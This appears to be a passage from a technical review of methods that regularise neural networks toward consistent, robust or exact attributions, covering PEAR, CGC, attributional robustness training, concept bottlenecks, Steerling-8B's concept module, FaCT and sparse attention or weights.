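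Their regulariser, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), compares the attributions a and b from two methods. Pearson correlation, p, compares the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation, s, compares the features' ranks by absolute score. The loss for one example is

(1 − λ) L − λ [μ s(a, b) + (1 − μ) p(a, b)]

where L is the task loss and μ divides the weight between the two correlations. The published formula adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, but minimising that version would reward disagreement.

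Pearson and Spearman correlations each miss differences that the other detects. The scores (10, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a Pearson correlation above 0.999 because the first feature dominates, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.2. The scores (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, −1) have a Pearson correlation of −1, but their Spearman correlation is 1 because the ranks ignore signs. Exact ranks have no useful derivative, so PEAR uses a smooth approximation to them.

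Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to increase agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, both of which are differentiable. They used three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On test examples from the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%.

Training also raised agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that were not in the loss, from 56% to 79%. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around an input, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Because LIME never uses gradients, this suggests that training changed the network's outputs around each input and not only its derivatives at single points.

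The table gives test accuracy in percent for μ = 0.75, the value used in most of the experiments. The linear model is logistic regression.

| Dataset | Linear model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Californian housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy as long as the network still beats the linear model, which is easier to explain. On the housing data, the strongest penalty cut the network's advantage from 3.3 points to less than one. With λ = 0.5 and Pearson correlation alone, the network's accuracy on that dataset was 80.3%, below the linear model's.

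A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so PEAR might work by making networks more linear. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues took planes through three data points, fitted a linear regression to the logit on each plane and measured the error. The error fell as λ increased. It fell by a similar amount when they used stronger weight decay instead of PEAR, but agreement hardly improved, so they concluded that making a network more linear is not enough to make its explanations agree.

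This test measures error in logits, and weight decay can make the logits smaller, so the error could fall without the function becoming any more linear. In that case, the correlations between attributions would stay the same. It therefore remains unclear how much of PEAR's benefit comes from linearity.

They also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless scores. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in the top five. PEAR reduced how often this happened in 12 of 18 comparisons. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the frequency fell from 43.1% to 0.1%, but for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, it rose from 8.7% to 20.4% on the housing data. With random scores, it would have been about 98%. The explanations were clearly not random, but the test does not show whether the real features' scores were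 correct.

### Heat maps that move with the image

Flipping a photograph should flip its heat map. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, train networks to have this property with a loss called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). Let g(x) be the Grad-CAM map of an image and T a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping. Transforming the original image's map gives T(g(x)), and computing a map for the transformed image gives g(T(x)). For image i in a batch of n, the loss compares them as follows:

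Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tᵢ(xᵢ))) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tⱼ(xⱼ))) / τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The two maps of image i form the positive pair, and the transformed map of image i forms a negative pair with the map of every other image in the batch. The loss falls as the positive pair becomes more similar and the negative pairs become less similar.

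CGC needs no human annotation because its target is the network's own map of the original image, with the known transformation applied to it. The maps of the original and transformed images both explain the class that the network predicts for the original, so the consistency loss does not need class labels either. Pillai and colleagues used CGC to train on ImageNet with labels for only 1% of the images. Applying the consistency loss to the other images raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.2%.

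Without negative pairs, a network can satisfy the loss with a uniform heat map, which looks the same after a flip or crop. When Pillai and colleagues removed the negative pairs, the share of the heat map inside the box around the object fell to 39.8%, compared with 54.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With negative pairs, the share was 71.8%, but accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

If a network's maps are all uniform, the positive pair is indistinguishable from the negative pairs and the loss is ln n, which is 3.47 for a batch of 32. The lowest possible loss for that batch size is about 1.65, which would require the original image's map to have no overlap with the other images' maps. On batches of 32 unseen images, the ordinary network's loss was 3.15 and the CGC network's was 2.64, so consistency improved on new images as well.

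On datasets with similar classes, CGC slightly improved accuracy, for example from 80.1% to 81.5% for birds and from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft. The improvement in heat maps was largely specific to Grad-CAM. With a different attribution method, the share inside the box rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%, although it had less room to improve. In one failure, the ordinary network's map for "dogsled" highlighted the sled, while the CGC network's map highlighted the dog. The consistency loss does not penalize this, because the dog moves with the image just as the sled does.

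### Stability under small perturbations

A change too small to see should also leave an attribution the same, but Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a carefully chosen one can rearrange a heat map without changing the prediction. Attributional robustness is resistance to such changes. For gradient attributions, it depends on how quickly the gradient changes:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the input. These methods often replace ReLU with softplus, because H is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

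In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues point out that a network can reduce a penalty on the Hessian's size without making its explanations more stable. If it divides all its logits by ten, the Hessian and the change in the gradient both shrink tenfold, but the predicted class and the normalised heat map stay the same. They therefore penalise the cosine distance between the gradients at the original and perturbed inputs, as well as the ordinary distance. For a perturbation of length ε, the cosine distance is at most about ε‖H‖/‖∇f‖, which does not change when the logits shrink.

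For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combined penalty raised the average cosine similarity between gradients before and after random noise from 0.72 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. A Hessian penalty reached a similarity of 0.86 and took about nine times as long as ordinary training, compared with four times for the combined penalty. The insertion score, which is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are restored in order of attribution, also rose from 40.8 to 53.4.

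Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, instead use an upper bound on how far the gradient g of the correct logit can change:

max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

Attributional robustness training (ART) is based on an upper bound on how much an attack can change a network's attributions. The bound is small when the gradient resembles the image. ART perturbs each image to make this resemblance as poor as possible, then trains the correct class's gradient to resemble the image more than the strongest wrong class's gradient does. On CIFAR-10, the most important pixels before and after an attack overlapped by 40% for an ordinary network, 69% after standard adversarial training and 93% after ART. ART lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 89.8%.

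Making the gradient resemble the image is sufficient for stability but not necessary, since a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every input, whether or not it resembles the image. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian point out in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) that this requirement can also be harmful, because it moves the attribution to the bright background when an object is darker than its surroundings.

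Stable attributions can also make the prediction more stable. If the scores add up to the logit, as completeness requires for a baseline with zero output, the logit cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. However, the attributions can change while the logit stays the same, for example when two scores swap values.

### Targets from measured outputs

CGC and these robustness methods compare maps derived from gradients, which can match without being faithful. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, obtain the target by showing the network parts of an image and measuring its output. They divide the image into 16 regions, start from a black image and reveal one region at a time. Each step reveals the region that gives the highest sum of three scores:

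- the probability of the predicted class when only the selected regions are visible
- the network's overall confidence when only those regions are visible
- one minus the probability of the predicted class when only the other regions are visible

The search stops when the first score reaches 0.7. The ordered list of regions becomes the target for a transformed copy of the image, such as its mirror image. Training uses the list only if the original prediction was correct and confident, and if the selected regions cover a small enough area.

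The network's search on the transformed image should select the corresponding regions in the same order. A program cannot differentiate through the discrete choices in a search, so Jiao and colleagues use a loss on the scores that determine them. Suppose the first i − 1 target regions are visible. Let qᵢ(r) be the total score after revealing region r next, and let rᵢ* be the correct next region. The ranking loss is

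L_rank = average over steps i and other regions r of ReLU(qᵢ(r) − qᵢ(rᵢ*) + δ)

where δ is a margin. If δ is 0.1 and the correct region scores 0.60, another region with a score of 0.55 adds a loss of 0.05, while one with a score of 0.40 adds nothing. A second term, ReLU(0.7 − P + δ), trains the network to recognise the class from the target regions alone, where P is its probability after the last of them.

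Both terms depend only on outputs, so training does not need double backpropagation. Training the vision transformer ViT-B took 5.4 hours per epoch, the same as with CGC, but used 38.9 GB of memory compared with CGC's 64.2 GB. To reach this speed, Jiao and colleagues applied the loss only once every 20 iterations and considered four candidate regions at a time.

The table gives their results for ViT-B on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Stability measures how much the selected regions overlap before and after a flip. Insertion measures the class probability as the search reveals regions, and deletion measures it as the search removes them, so a lower deletion score is better. The CGC network used Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for transformers, in place of Grad-CAM.

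| Training | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.6 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| CGC | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Search-based loss | 93.3 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

All three attribution measures use the same search as the training, which favours the new method. The second loss term also trains the network to classify partly blacked-out images. This practice could raise the insertion score even if the network used the same evidence as before on complete images. On the full ImageNet, the share of the attribution inside the object's box rose from 55.1% to 68.3% with the search, but only from 74.0% to 75.0% with Grad-ECLIP.

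The stability measure also rewards compact attributions. If the regions selected before and after the flip together cover more than two-thirds of the image, their overlap is multiplied by the fraction that remains uncovered. Suppose each selection covers 55% of the image, the original network's average, and the overlap is 0.50. Together they cover 73%, so the score is 0.13. If each selection instead covers 31%, the average after training, and the overlap is 0.27, the score is also 0.27. The score can therefore double while the overlap falls by almost half. The averages do not show whether this happened, and the paper gives the average after training as 24%, 31% and 37% in different places for what appears to be the same network.

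Accuracy on transformed images is more independent evidence because it does not use the search. On ImageNet, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and scaled images rose by only 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, another image network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points, respectively. ConvNeXt-B also became slightly less accurate on cropped and rotated images.

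### Consistent attributions can be wrong

When Joo and colleagues made their cosine penalty too strong, the network's heat maps highlighted edges in every image. The maps were very stable but had low insertion scores. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes consistency from faithfulness for brain scans, where a consistent map can still highlight a shortcut.

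The same problem affects concepts in the bird model that predicts wing attributes from the head. Flipping the image moves the head and the heat map together, so the consistency loss can be zero even though the "red wing" prediction does not depend on the wing. Agreement between methods does not reveal the error either, because every method can correctly show that the concept affects the output.

### When agreement and concentration conflict

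Explanation methods can agree perfectly on a model that uses many concepts, so agreement does not make a model rely on only a few. In a linear classifier where 32 concepts each contribute 0.1, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and Shapley values all give the same scores, and the effective number of concepts is 32. Extreme concentration can produce agreement, because if an output depends on only one concept, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose scores sum to the change in output, both assign the whole change to that concept.

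Between these extremes, the measure of agreement matters. Suppose a harmless change alters each of the bird's contributions by up to 0.05. Contributions of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 keep their order, but four contributions of 0.8 can end up in any order. Rankings are therefore more stable when contributions are concentrated rather than evenly spread among the main concepts. Sarkar and colleagues observed that evenly spread attributions were less robust to attacks, so one of their regularisers moves the correct class's attribution away from a uniform distribution and the strongest wrong class's towards it. A second regulariser penalises changes more heavily at pixels that were already important. Together, the two regularisers improved measures of robustness by about 3% to 9% over earlier methods on several image datasets.

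Cosine similarity has the opposite effect on equal contributions. If four contributions of 0.8 each change by up to 0.05, their cosine similarity with the originals stays above 0.99, whatever order the changes put them in. A model can therefore achieve agreement easily by spreading the evidence, as CGC does when it is trained without negative pairs and produces uniform maps.

Strong concentration can also lower rank agreement among the concepts that hardly matter. If four of 112 concepts provide almost the whole logit, the other 108 may have tiny contributions whose order is mostly noise. A Spearman correlation over all 112 would depend mainly on this noise, so comparing only the largest contributions or using Pearson correlation makes more sense.

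Near-duplicate concepts, such as "red wing" and "red shoulder", can make concentration conflict with consistency, because a concentration penalty favours using only one of them for each photograph. If flipping a photograph moved a contribution of 2.0 from one to the other and left the remaining contributions of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged, the cosine similarity between the contributions before and after the flip would be only 0.16. Splitting the 2.0 equally between the two concepts would be stable but less concentrated. Combining both penalties would favour using the same concept before and after the flip.

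A consistency loss for concepts would also use transformations differently from CGC. Flipping an image should move its heat map but leave the contribution of the concept "red wing" unchanged. Cropping out the wing should remove that contribution, so the loss should include only crops that keep the relevant evidence.

Negative pairs would also need to change. Two photographs of the same species should often have similar concept contributions, but CGC's loss would push them apart. The loss could take negative pairs only from different species, or replace them with a concentration penalty, which also discourages uniform attributions. The penalty alone would not stop the network from relying on the same concept for every photograph, but the classification loss would discourage this whenever that concept could not distinguish the species.

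## Models built so that concept contributions are exact

The penalties described so far apply to networks in which a concept's contribution is usually an estimate. A different approach changes the network so that each logit is a sum with one term per concept, and each term is that concept's exact contribution to the logit.

### Linear output layers

The simplest such network is a concept bottleneck with a linear output layer, like the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues. With concept activations cⱼ, weights w_yj and a constant b_y, the logit of class y is

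ℓ_y = b_y + Σⱼ w_yj cⱼ

The logit's derivative with respect to cⱼ is the constant w_yj, so activation times gradient is w_yj cⱼ, exactly what concept j adds to the logit. Unlike a self-explaining network, whose weights vary with the input, this network needs no penalty to make activation times gradient match the concept's contribution.

The contributions still depend on what counts as zero. Suppose the concept "red wing" has an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 2.0, so it contributes 2.0 to the logit. If its average activation is 0.3 and the developer first subtracts each concept's average from its activations, "red wing" contributes 1.4, and the other 0.6 becomes part of the constant term. The logit is the same and both contributions are exact, but the first is measured relative to a bird that lacks the concept and the second relative to an average bird.

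### Sparse output layers

A classifier with 112 attributes can use all of them for every species, which would make its explanations exact but long. A common remedy is to train the concept layer first, freeze it, and then fit the output layer with a penalty on its weights:

L + λ Σ_y Σⱼ [α |w_yj| + ½(1 − α) w_yj²]

This is the elastic net, applied here to weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. Researchers count the nonzero weights of each class and call the average over classes the number of effective concepts. This differs from the effective number of concepts, which depends on shares of attribution. The bird with contributions of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 has four nonzero weights but an effective number of 2.16.

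To impose a cap of five, a developer can raise λ until classes average about five nonzero weights, then delete the smallest weights from any class that has more. The effective number of concepts then cannot exceed five for any logit on any image. An attribution penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it only lowers an average over the training data. However, the output layer uses the same concepts for every photograph of a species, so if a branch hides the wing, the model cannot switch to a concept outside its five. Explaining why one species scored higher than another can also take ten concepts, because each logit has its own five.

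Capping the number of weights per class also makes it harder for meaningless concepts to match the original network's accuracy. Suppose the hidden layer has two values, h₁ and h₂, and someone names h₁ + h₂ "red wing" and h₁ − h₂ "curved beak" without looking at any birds. If the original network's logit was h₁, the output layer can reproduce it by adding half of each concept. The contributions are exact, even though the names have nothing to do with the image. In general, once there are as many independent concept directions as hidden dimensions, an unrestricted output layer can recover any linear function of the hidden layer, so randomly chosen concepts give the same accuracy as the original network. With only a few weights per class, this is usually impossible.

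### Concept leakage

The main failure of concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which an activation carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose two species both have red wings, so the correct label for "red wing" is 1 for both. The network computes 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both values are on the correct side of 0.5, and the concept losses are small, at 0.073 and 0.030. But an output weight of 100 turns the difference of 0.04 into a difference of 4 in the logit, which multiplies the odds by about 55. The explanation attributes the decision to red wings, even though both species have them. If a person sets both activations to 1, the model can no longer use the concept to tell the species apart.

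In leakage, an activation contains information beyond its label. The bird models that predict wing attributes from the head have a different fault, because their evidence comes from the wrong part of the image even though an activation may contain no more than its label.

Training the concept and output layers together encourages leakage, because the task loss rewards any useful information in an activation. Koh and colleagues offered the alternative of training the output layer on the correct concept labels instead of the network's predictions. Because these labels are all zeros and ones, training does not reward weights that exploit the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. Rounding the activations also removes the information hidden in their exact values, but it discards genuine uncertainty, for example about a blurred wing.

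Using fewer concepts can make leakage worse. Seven yes-or-no concepts have only 128 combinations, so a model that tells 200 species apart with seven such concepts must be using extra information. In joint training, a concentration penalty therefore favors packing more information into each activation. Freezing the concept layer before making the output layer sparse removes this pressure, but not any leakage already present. Another option is to add unnamed variables for information that the named concepts do not cover.

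### The concept module of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters developed by Guide Labs, uses both named and unnamed concepts. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Madsen and colleagues placed a concept module between the transformer and the output layer.

For each token, the transformer computes a hidden state h. The known head turns h into activations kᵢ between 0 and 1 for about 33,000 labelled concepts. The unknown head computes activations uⱼ for about three times as many concepts without labels. Each concept also has a learned vector, its embedding, written Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module then rebuilds the hidden state:

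k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢ Kᵢ

û = Σⱼ uⱼ Uⱼ

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer is linear, so the logit of token y splits into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual:

ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and its embedding's inner product with W_y is 1.5, the concept contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. With ε held fixed, the derivative with respect to kᵢ is Kᵢ · W_y, so activation times gradient is again the exact contribution.

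Holding the residual ε fixed is essential when setting a concept to zero, because k̂, û and ε add up to h by definition. If ε were recalculated, it would absorb exactly what the concept had lost, and the logit would not change. For the same reason, any list of concepts gives an exact decomposition of h if the residual makes up the difference. So does a sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model, if its reconstruction error counts as a residual. An exact sum is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter. The size of the residual and whether the model has learned to work without it matter more.

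An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, so concepts accounted for the whole logit. Madsen and colleagues tested this option for Steerling-8B but kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much.

The known concepts come from an automatic pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, producing 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs clustered these into the concept library and trained an annotator to label the rest of the data. In checks of the pipeline, a tag or concept passed if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning it was at least minimally present in the passage. The concepts were named before the model existed, but machines supplied the names and most of the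 labels.

The masking objective also provides a baseline for Integrated Gradients on the input tokens. The path runs from the embedding of the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information, to the embedding of the actual token. The mask embedding is a better justified baseline than a zero vector, although the points between the mask and token embeddings do not occur in training.

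### What each training loss does

The language modelling loss is the cross-entropy for the masked tokens, computed from h̄. It trains the concept module to help predict these tokens but does not require a concept to match its name.

The concept loss supplies that requirement. A label only states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss combines the activations at the passage's masked tokens:

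k_passage = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is the binary cross-entropy between this value and the label. One active token is enough to satisfy this loss, so it gives little control over *where* a concept becomes active. Ismail and colleagues describe a missing label as unknown rather than negative, but the loss penalises an unlabelled concept for being active.

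The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to represent what the labelled concepts leave out. If h is (3, 1) and the embeddings of the correct known concepts add up to (2, 0), the target for û is (1, 1). The loss is the squared distance between û and this target. If û matches the target exactly and the known concepts are correct, the residual is zero.

The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û so that the unknown head does not duplicate the known concepts. It detects only linear relationships, which Madsen and colleagues consider sufficient because the output layer is linear. Both this loss and the reconstruction loss update only the unknown head, so they do not train the transformer to produce hidden states that are easier to describe with named concepts.

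Early in training, Guide Labs replaced the known head's predictions with the correct labels, which protects against leakage. It reduced the share of predictions replaced to half during pretraining and to zero by the end of mid-training, a shorter second stage on 150 billion tokens. From then on, the concept loss is the main defence against leakage through the known concepts. Guide Labs also applied dropout to the residual ε, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards, which discourages the model from relying on it.

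Mid-training added two losses for steering, in which a user adds a concept's embedding to the hidden states to change the text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested did not become active at any steering strength. The concepts' contributions to a logit were exact, but the formula covers only the last step, not how a change affects earlier layers. The *respond* loss trains the known head to activate the added concept, and the *express* loss raises the probability of words characteristic of it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the target concept's average presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 over all of mid-training.

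Madsen and colleagues directly limit the spread of concept contributions, which none of these losses penalises. From mid-training onwards, the module keeps only the 32 largest known activations and the 128 largest unknown ones at each token.

### How many concepts carry an output

A logit in Steerling-8B therefore depends on at most 160 concepts and the residual. That is a small part of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, but still a long explanation. The effective number could be from 1 to 160, depending on how evenly the concepts contribute. Madsen and colleagues add up contributions over tokens to report them for whole passages. Each token can select different concepts, so ten tokens could involve up to 1,600. A display of the top five concepts leaves out the rest.

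The paper's measure of concept contribution answers a different question. It is the share of the logit that comes from concepts rather than the residual:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average was 0.876 after mid-training. Known and unknown concepts count equally, so the value does not measure how much of an output comes from known concepts. For example, if the known concepts contribute 1.0, the unknown ones 3.0 and the residual 0.6, the result is 0.87, and it stays the same if the known and unknown contributions are swapped. A developer who wanted shorter explanations could add an entropy penalty on the 160 contributions without needing double backpropagation.

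### Scaling and benchmark results

All figures for Steerling-8B discussed here come from its developer, Guide Labs. The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. For a fixed concept library, the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the transformer grows faster, so the module's share falls as models get larger. The module makes up about 89% of the total with a transformer of 10 million parameters, and Guide Labs expects it to make up less than 1% in the largest models.

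Madsen and colleagues measured the module's effect on performance by training autoregressive and diffusion models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. In the fitted curves, ten times more compute lowers the loss of the best autoregressive model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions are 12% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, whose oversized concept libraries raise their loss, so the curves do not show that the module improves large models.

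A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was close, but it doesn't show how the same 8-billion-parameter model would have performed without the module. The four interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small models, but not all of them improved steadily during Steerling-8B's training. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell to 1.55 in mid-training and reached 2.86 after instruction tuning.

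Guide Labs compared the model with others of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. Each column uses a different set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
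| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind. After instruction tuning, the other five average 45.4, and the gap grows to about 12 points, or 26%. Because the models also differ in compute and data, we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concept module and how much from less training. Guide Labs took most of the other models' scores from published reports, whose test settings may differ.

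### FaCT

A linear output layer gives exact contributions only for concepts immediately before it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, extended the idea to concepts at several depths of an image network. They use B-cos layers, which have no bias and respond most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the weights. For a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

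f(x) = (w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

For B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the inner product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is their product, 1.8. With the cosine held at 0.6, the unit is a linear function with weights (0.6, 0), and the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0. A stack of such layers also reduces to a single matrix W̃(x) for each input, the product of the layers' effective weight matrices, so f(x) = W̃(x)x.

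These contributions always add up to the output, but they do not always predict the effect of a change. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, although that input's contribution was 0. The ordinary gradient also accounts for the change in the cosine. Multiplied by the input, it gives scores of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. These scores predict that removing the second input raises the output to 2.95, close to the true value of 3. They also predict that removing the first input lowers the output to −1.15, but the true output is 0, as the B-cos contributions imply. Gradient times activation thus equals a B-cos contribution only if the program holds the cosine factors fixed during differentiation.

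FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder without biases into a trained B-cos network and passes only its reconstruction to the later layers. Unlike Steerling-8B, it discards the reconstruction error, so no residual reaches the output. The B-cos network stays frozen, and the autoencoder trains only to reconstruct its activations. The autoencoder uses no labels and learns 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share. A separate labelling tool can suggest names for the concepts.

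To explain a logit, a program combines the effective weights of the later layers with the autoencoder's decoder, which gives a weight for each concept at each position in the image. It multiplies each weight by the concept's activation at that position and adds up the positions to get the concept's contribution. The contributions of all concepts add up to the logit. The program can then trace a concept back through the autoencoder's encoder and the earlier layers to the pixels, whose contributions add up to the concept's activation. For one photograph of a school bus, a yellow colour concept in an early layer contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The same method works between layers. A curve concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a wheel concept in a later layer.

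Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also introduced the C²-score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. This differs from consistency between attribution methods or between transformed copies of an image. For each image, they average the features of DINOv2, a large vision network, over the pixels that activate the concept. They compare these averages between images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtract the result for a random concept. In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% at every layer tested. On the bird photographs, a smaller network lost less than 1% in accuracy, and the score in its last block was 0.58 for FaCT's concepts, compared with 0.32 for the network's own channels.

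The score depends on which things DINOv2 represents as similar, but it agrees reasonably well with human judgement. In a study with 38 people, it correlated positively with every participant's ratings of how interpretable the concepts were, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. Some concepts still received low ratings, so a concept can have an exact contribution without being interpretable.

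To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than by plain gradients or Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The comparison somewhat favours FaCT, because its large concept vocabulary limited the Sobol method, for computational reasons, to 4 sampling designs per image, compared with 32 in earlier work.

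FaCT's explanations are exact but not necessarily short. In most versions, the autoencoder keeps 8 to 32 concepts at each position. With 16 concepts at each of 49 positions, one image could activate up to 784, though far fewer account for 80% of the positive contribution. In early layers, however, a few concepts are active in every image, and deleting them causes much of the initial drop in accuracy. They may represent an average activation that the network would otherwise store in its biases. If such a concept dominated a logit, the explanation would be concentrated but would give little information about the particular image.

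### Sparse attention

Concept modules and sparse output layers reduce the number of terms in the final sum, but a language model can still compute each term through a dense network of connections. Some researchers therefore make the connections sparse too.

In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens. The usual softmax gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so a penalty can shrink a connection without removing it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate that is either open or closed. A head compares token i's query vector qᵢ with token j's key vector kⱼ, and the gate opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ). An inner product of −4, for example, opens it about 2% of the time. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of connections, which training minimises while keeping the language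 modelling loss below a limit τ:

Σ (expected connections) + λ(L − τ)

Here λ multiplies the task loss, not the penalty. When the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training removes more connections. When the loss rises above the limit, λ grows until performance recovers.

Draye and colleagues applied this to two models that were already trained. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. In a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible connections if each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens, so 0.22% of them is fewer than five. The target loss was slightly higher than the original loss, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo.

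The sparse models also needed fewer components to perform a task. For copying a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks and both models, the number of heads fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of connections by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

Draye and colleagues then built attribution graphs for GPT-2, with features from transcoders. They measured how much of each link between two features passed through each attention head and each query–key pair. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. Closed connections contribute exactly zero, so skipping them cut the time per graph from hours to minutes. When the sparse model completed "The opposite of 'large' is"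 with "small", five heads carried 80% of the attribution between the "large" features and the answer, compared with more than forty in the original.

These attribution results come from ten graphs and one small model. The sparse and original versions also had separate transcoders, so some of the difference could come from how well each transcoder worked.

### Sparse weights and what each constraint covers

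Sparse attention leaves the model's weight matrices dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They remove everything a simple task does not need and study the small circuit that remains. At a given size, models with sparser weights are less capable, but larger models improve this trade-off. It was difficult to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

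The approaches constrain different parts of the computation:

| Approach | What it constrains | Limit on concepts per output | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse output layer | Weights from concepts to classes | The cap for each class | How the network computes each concept |
| Steerling-8B | Form of the final hidden state | 160 per token, plus a residual | The transformer before the module |
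| FaCT | Form of a chosen layer, and of the layers around it | 8 to 32 per position in most versions | Whether people can recognise the concepts |
| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | None | What information each connection carries |
| Sparse weights | Connections between neurons | None | What each neuron represents |

One attention connection can carry a vector that contains many concepts. A model could therefore have the simplest possible attention pattern, reading all its evidence from one earlier token through one head, and still have an effective number of concepts of 32, with each concept contributing 0.1 to the logit. A logit could also depend on a single concept that hundreds of heads helped to compute. The concept attribution would then have one entry, but explaining how the model arrived at that concept would still require tracing hundreds of connections.

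## How to test a regularised model against post-hoc attribution

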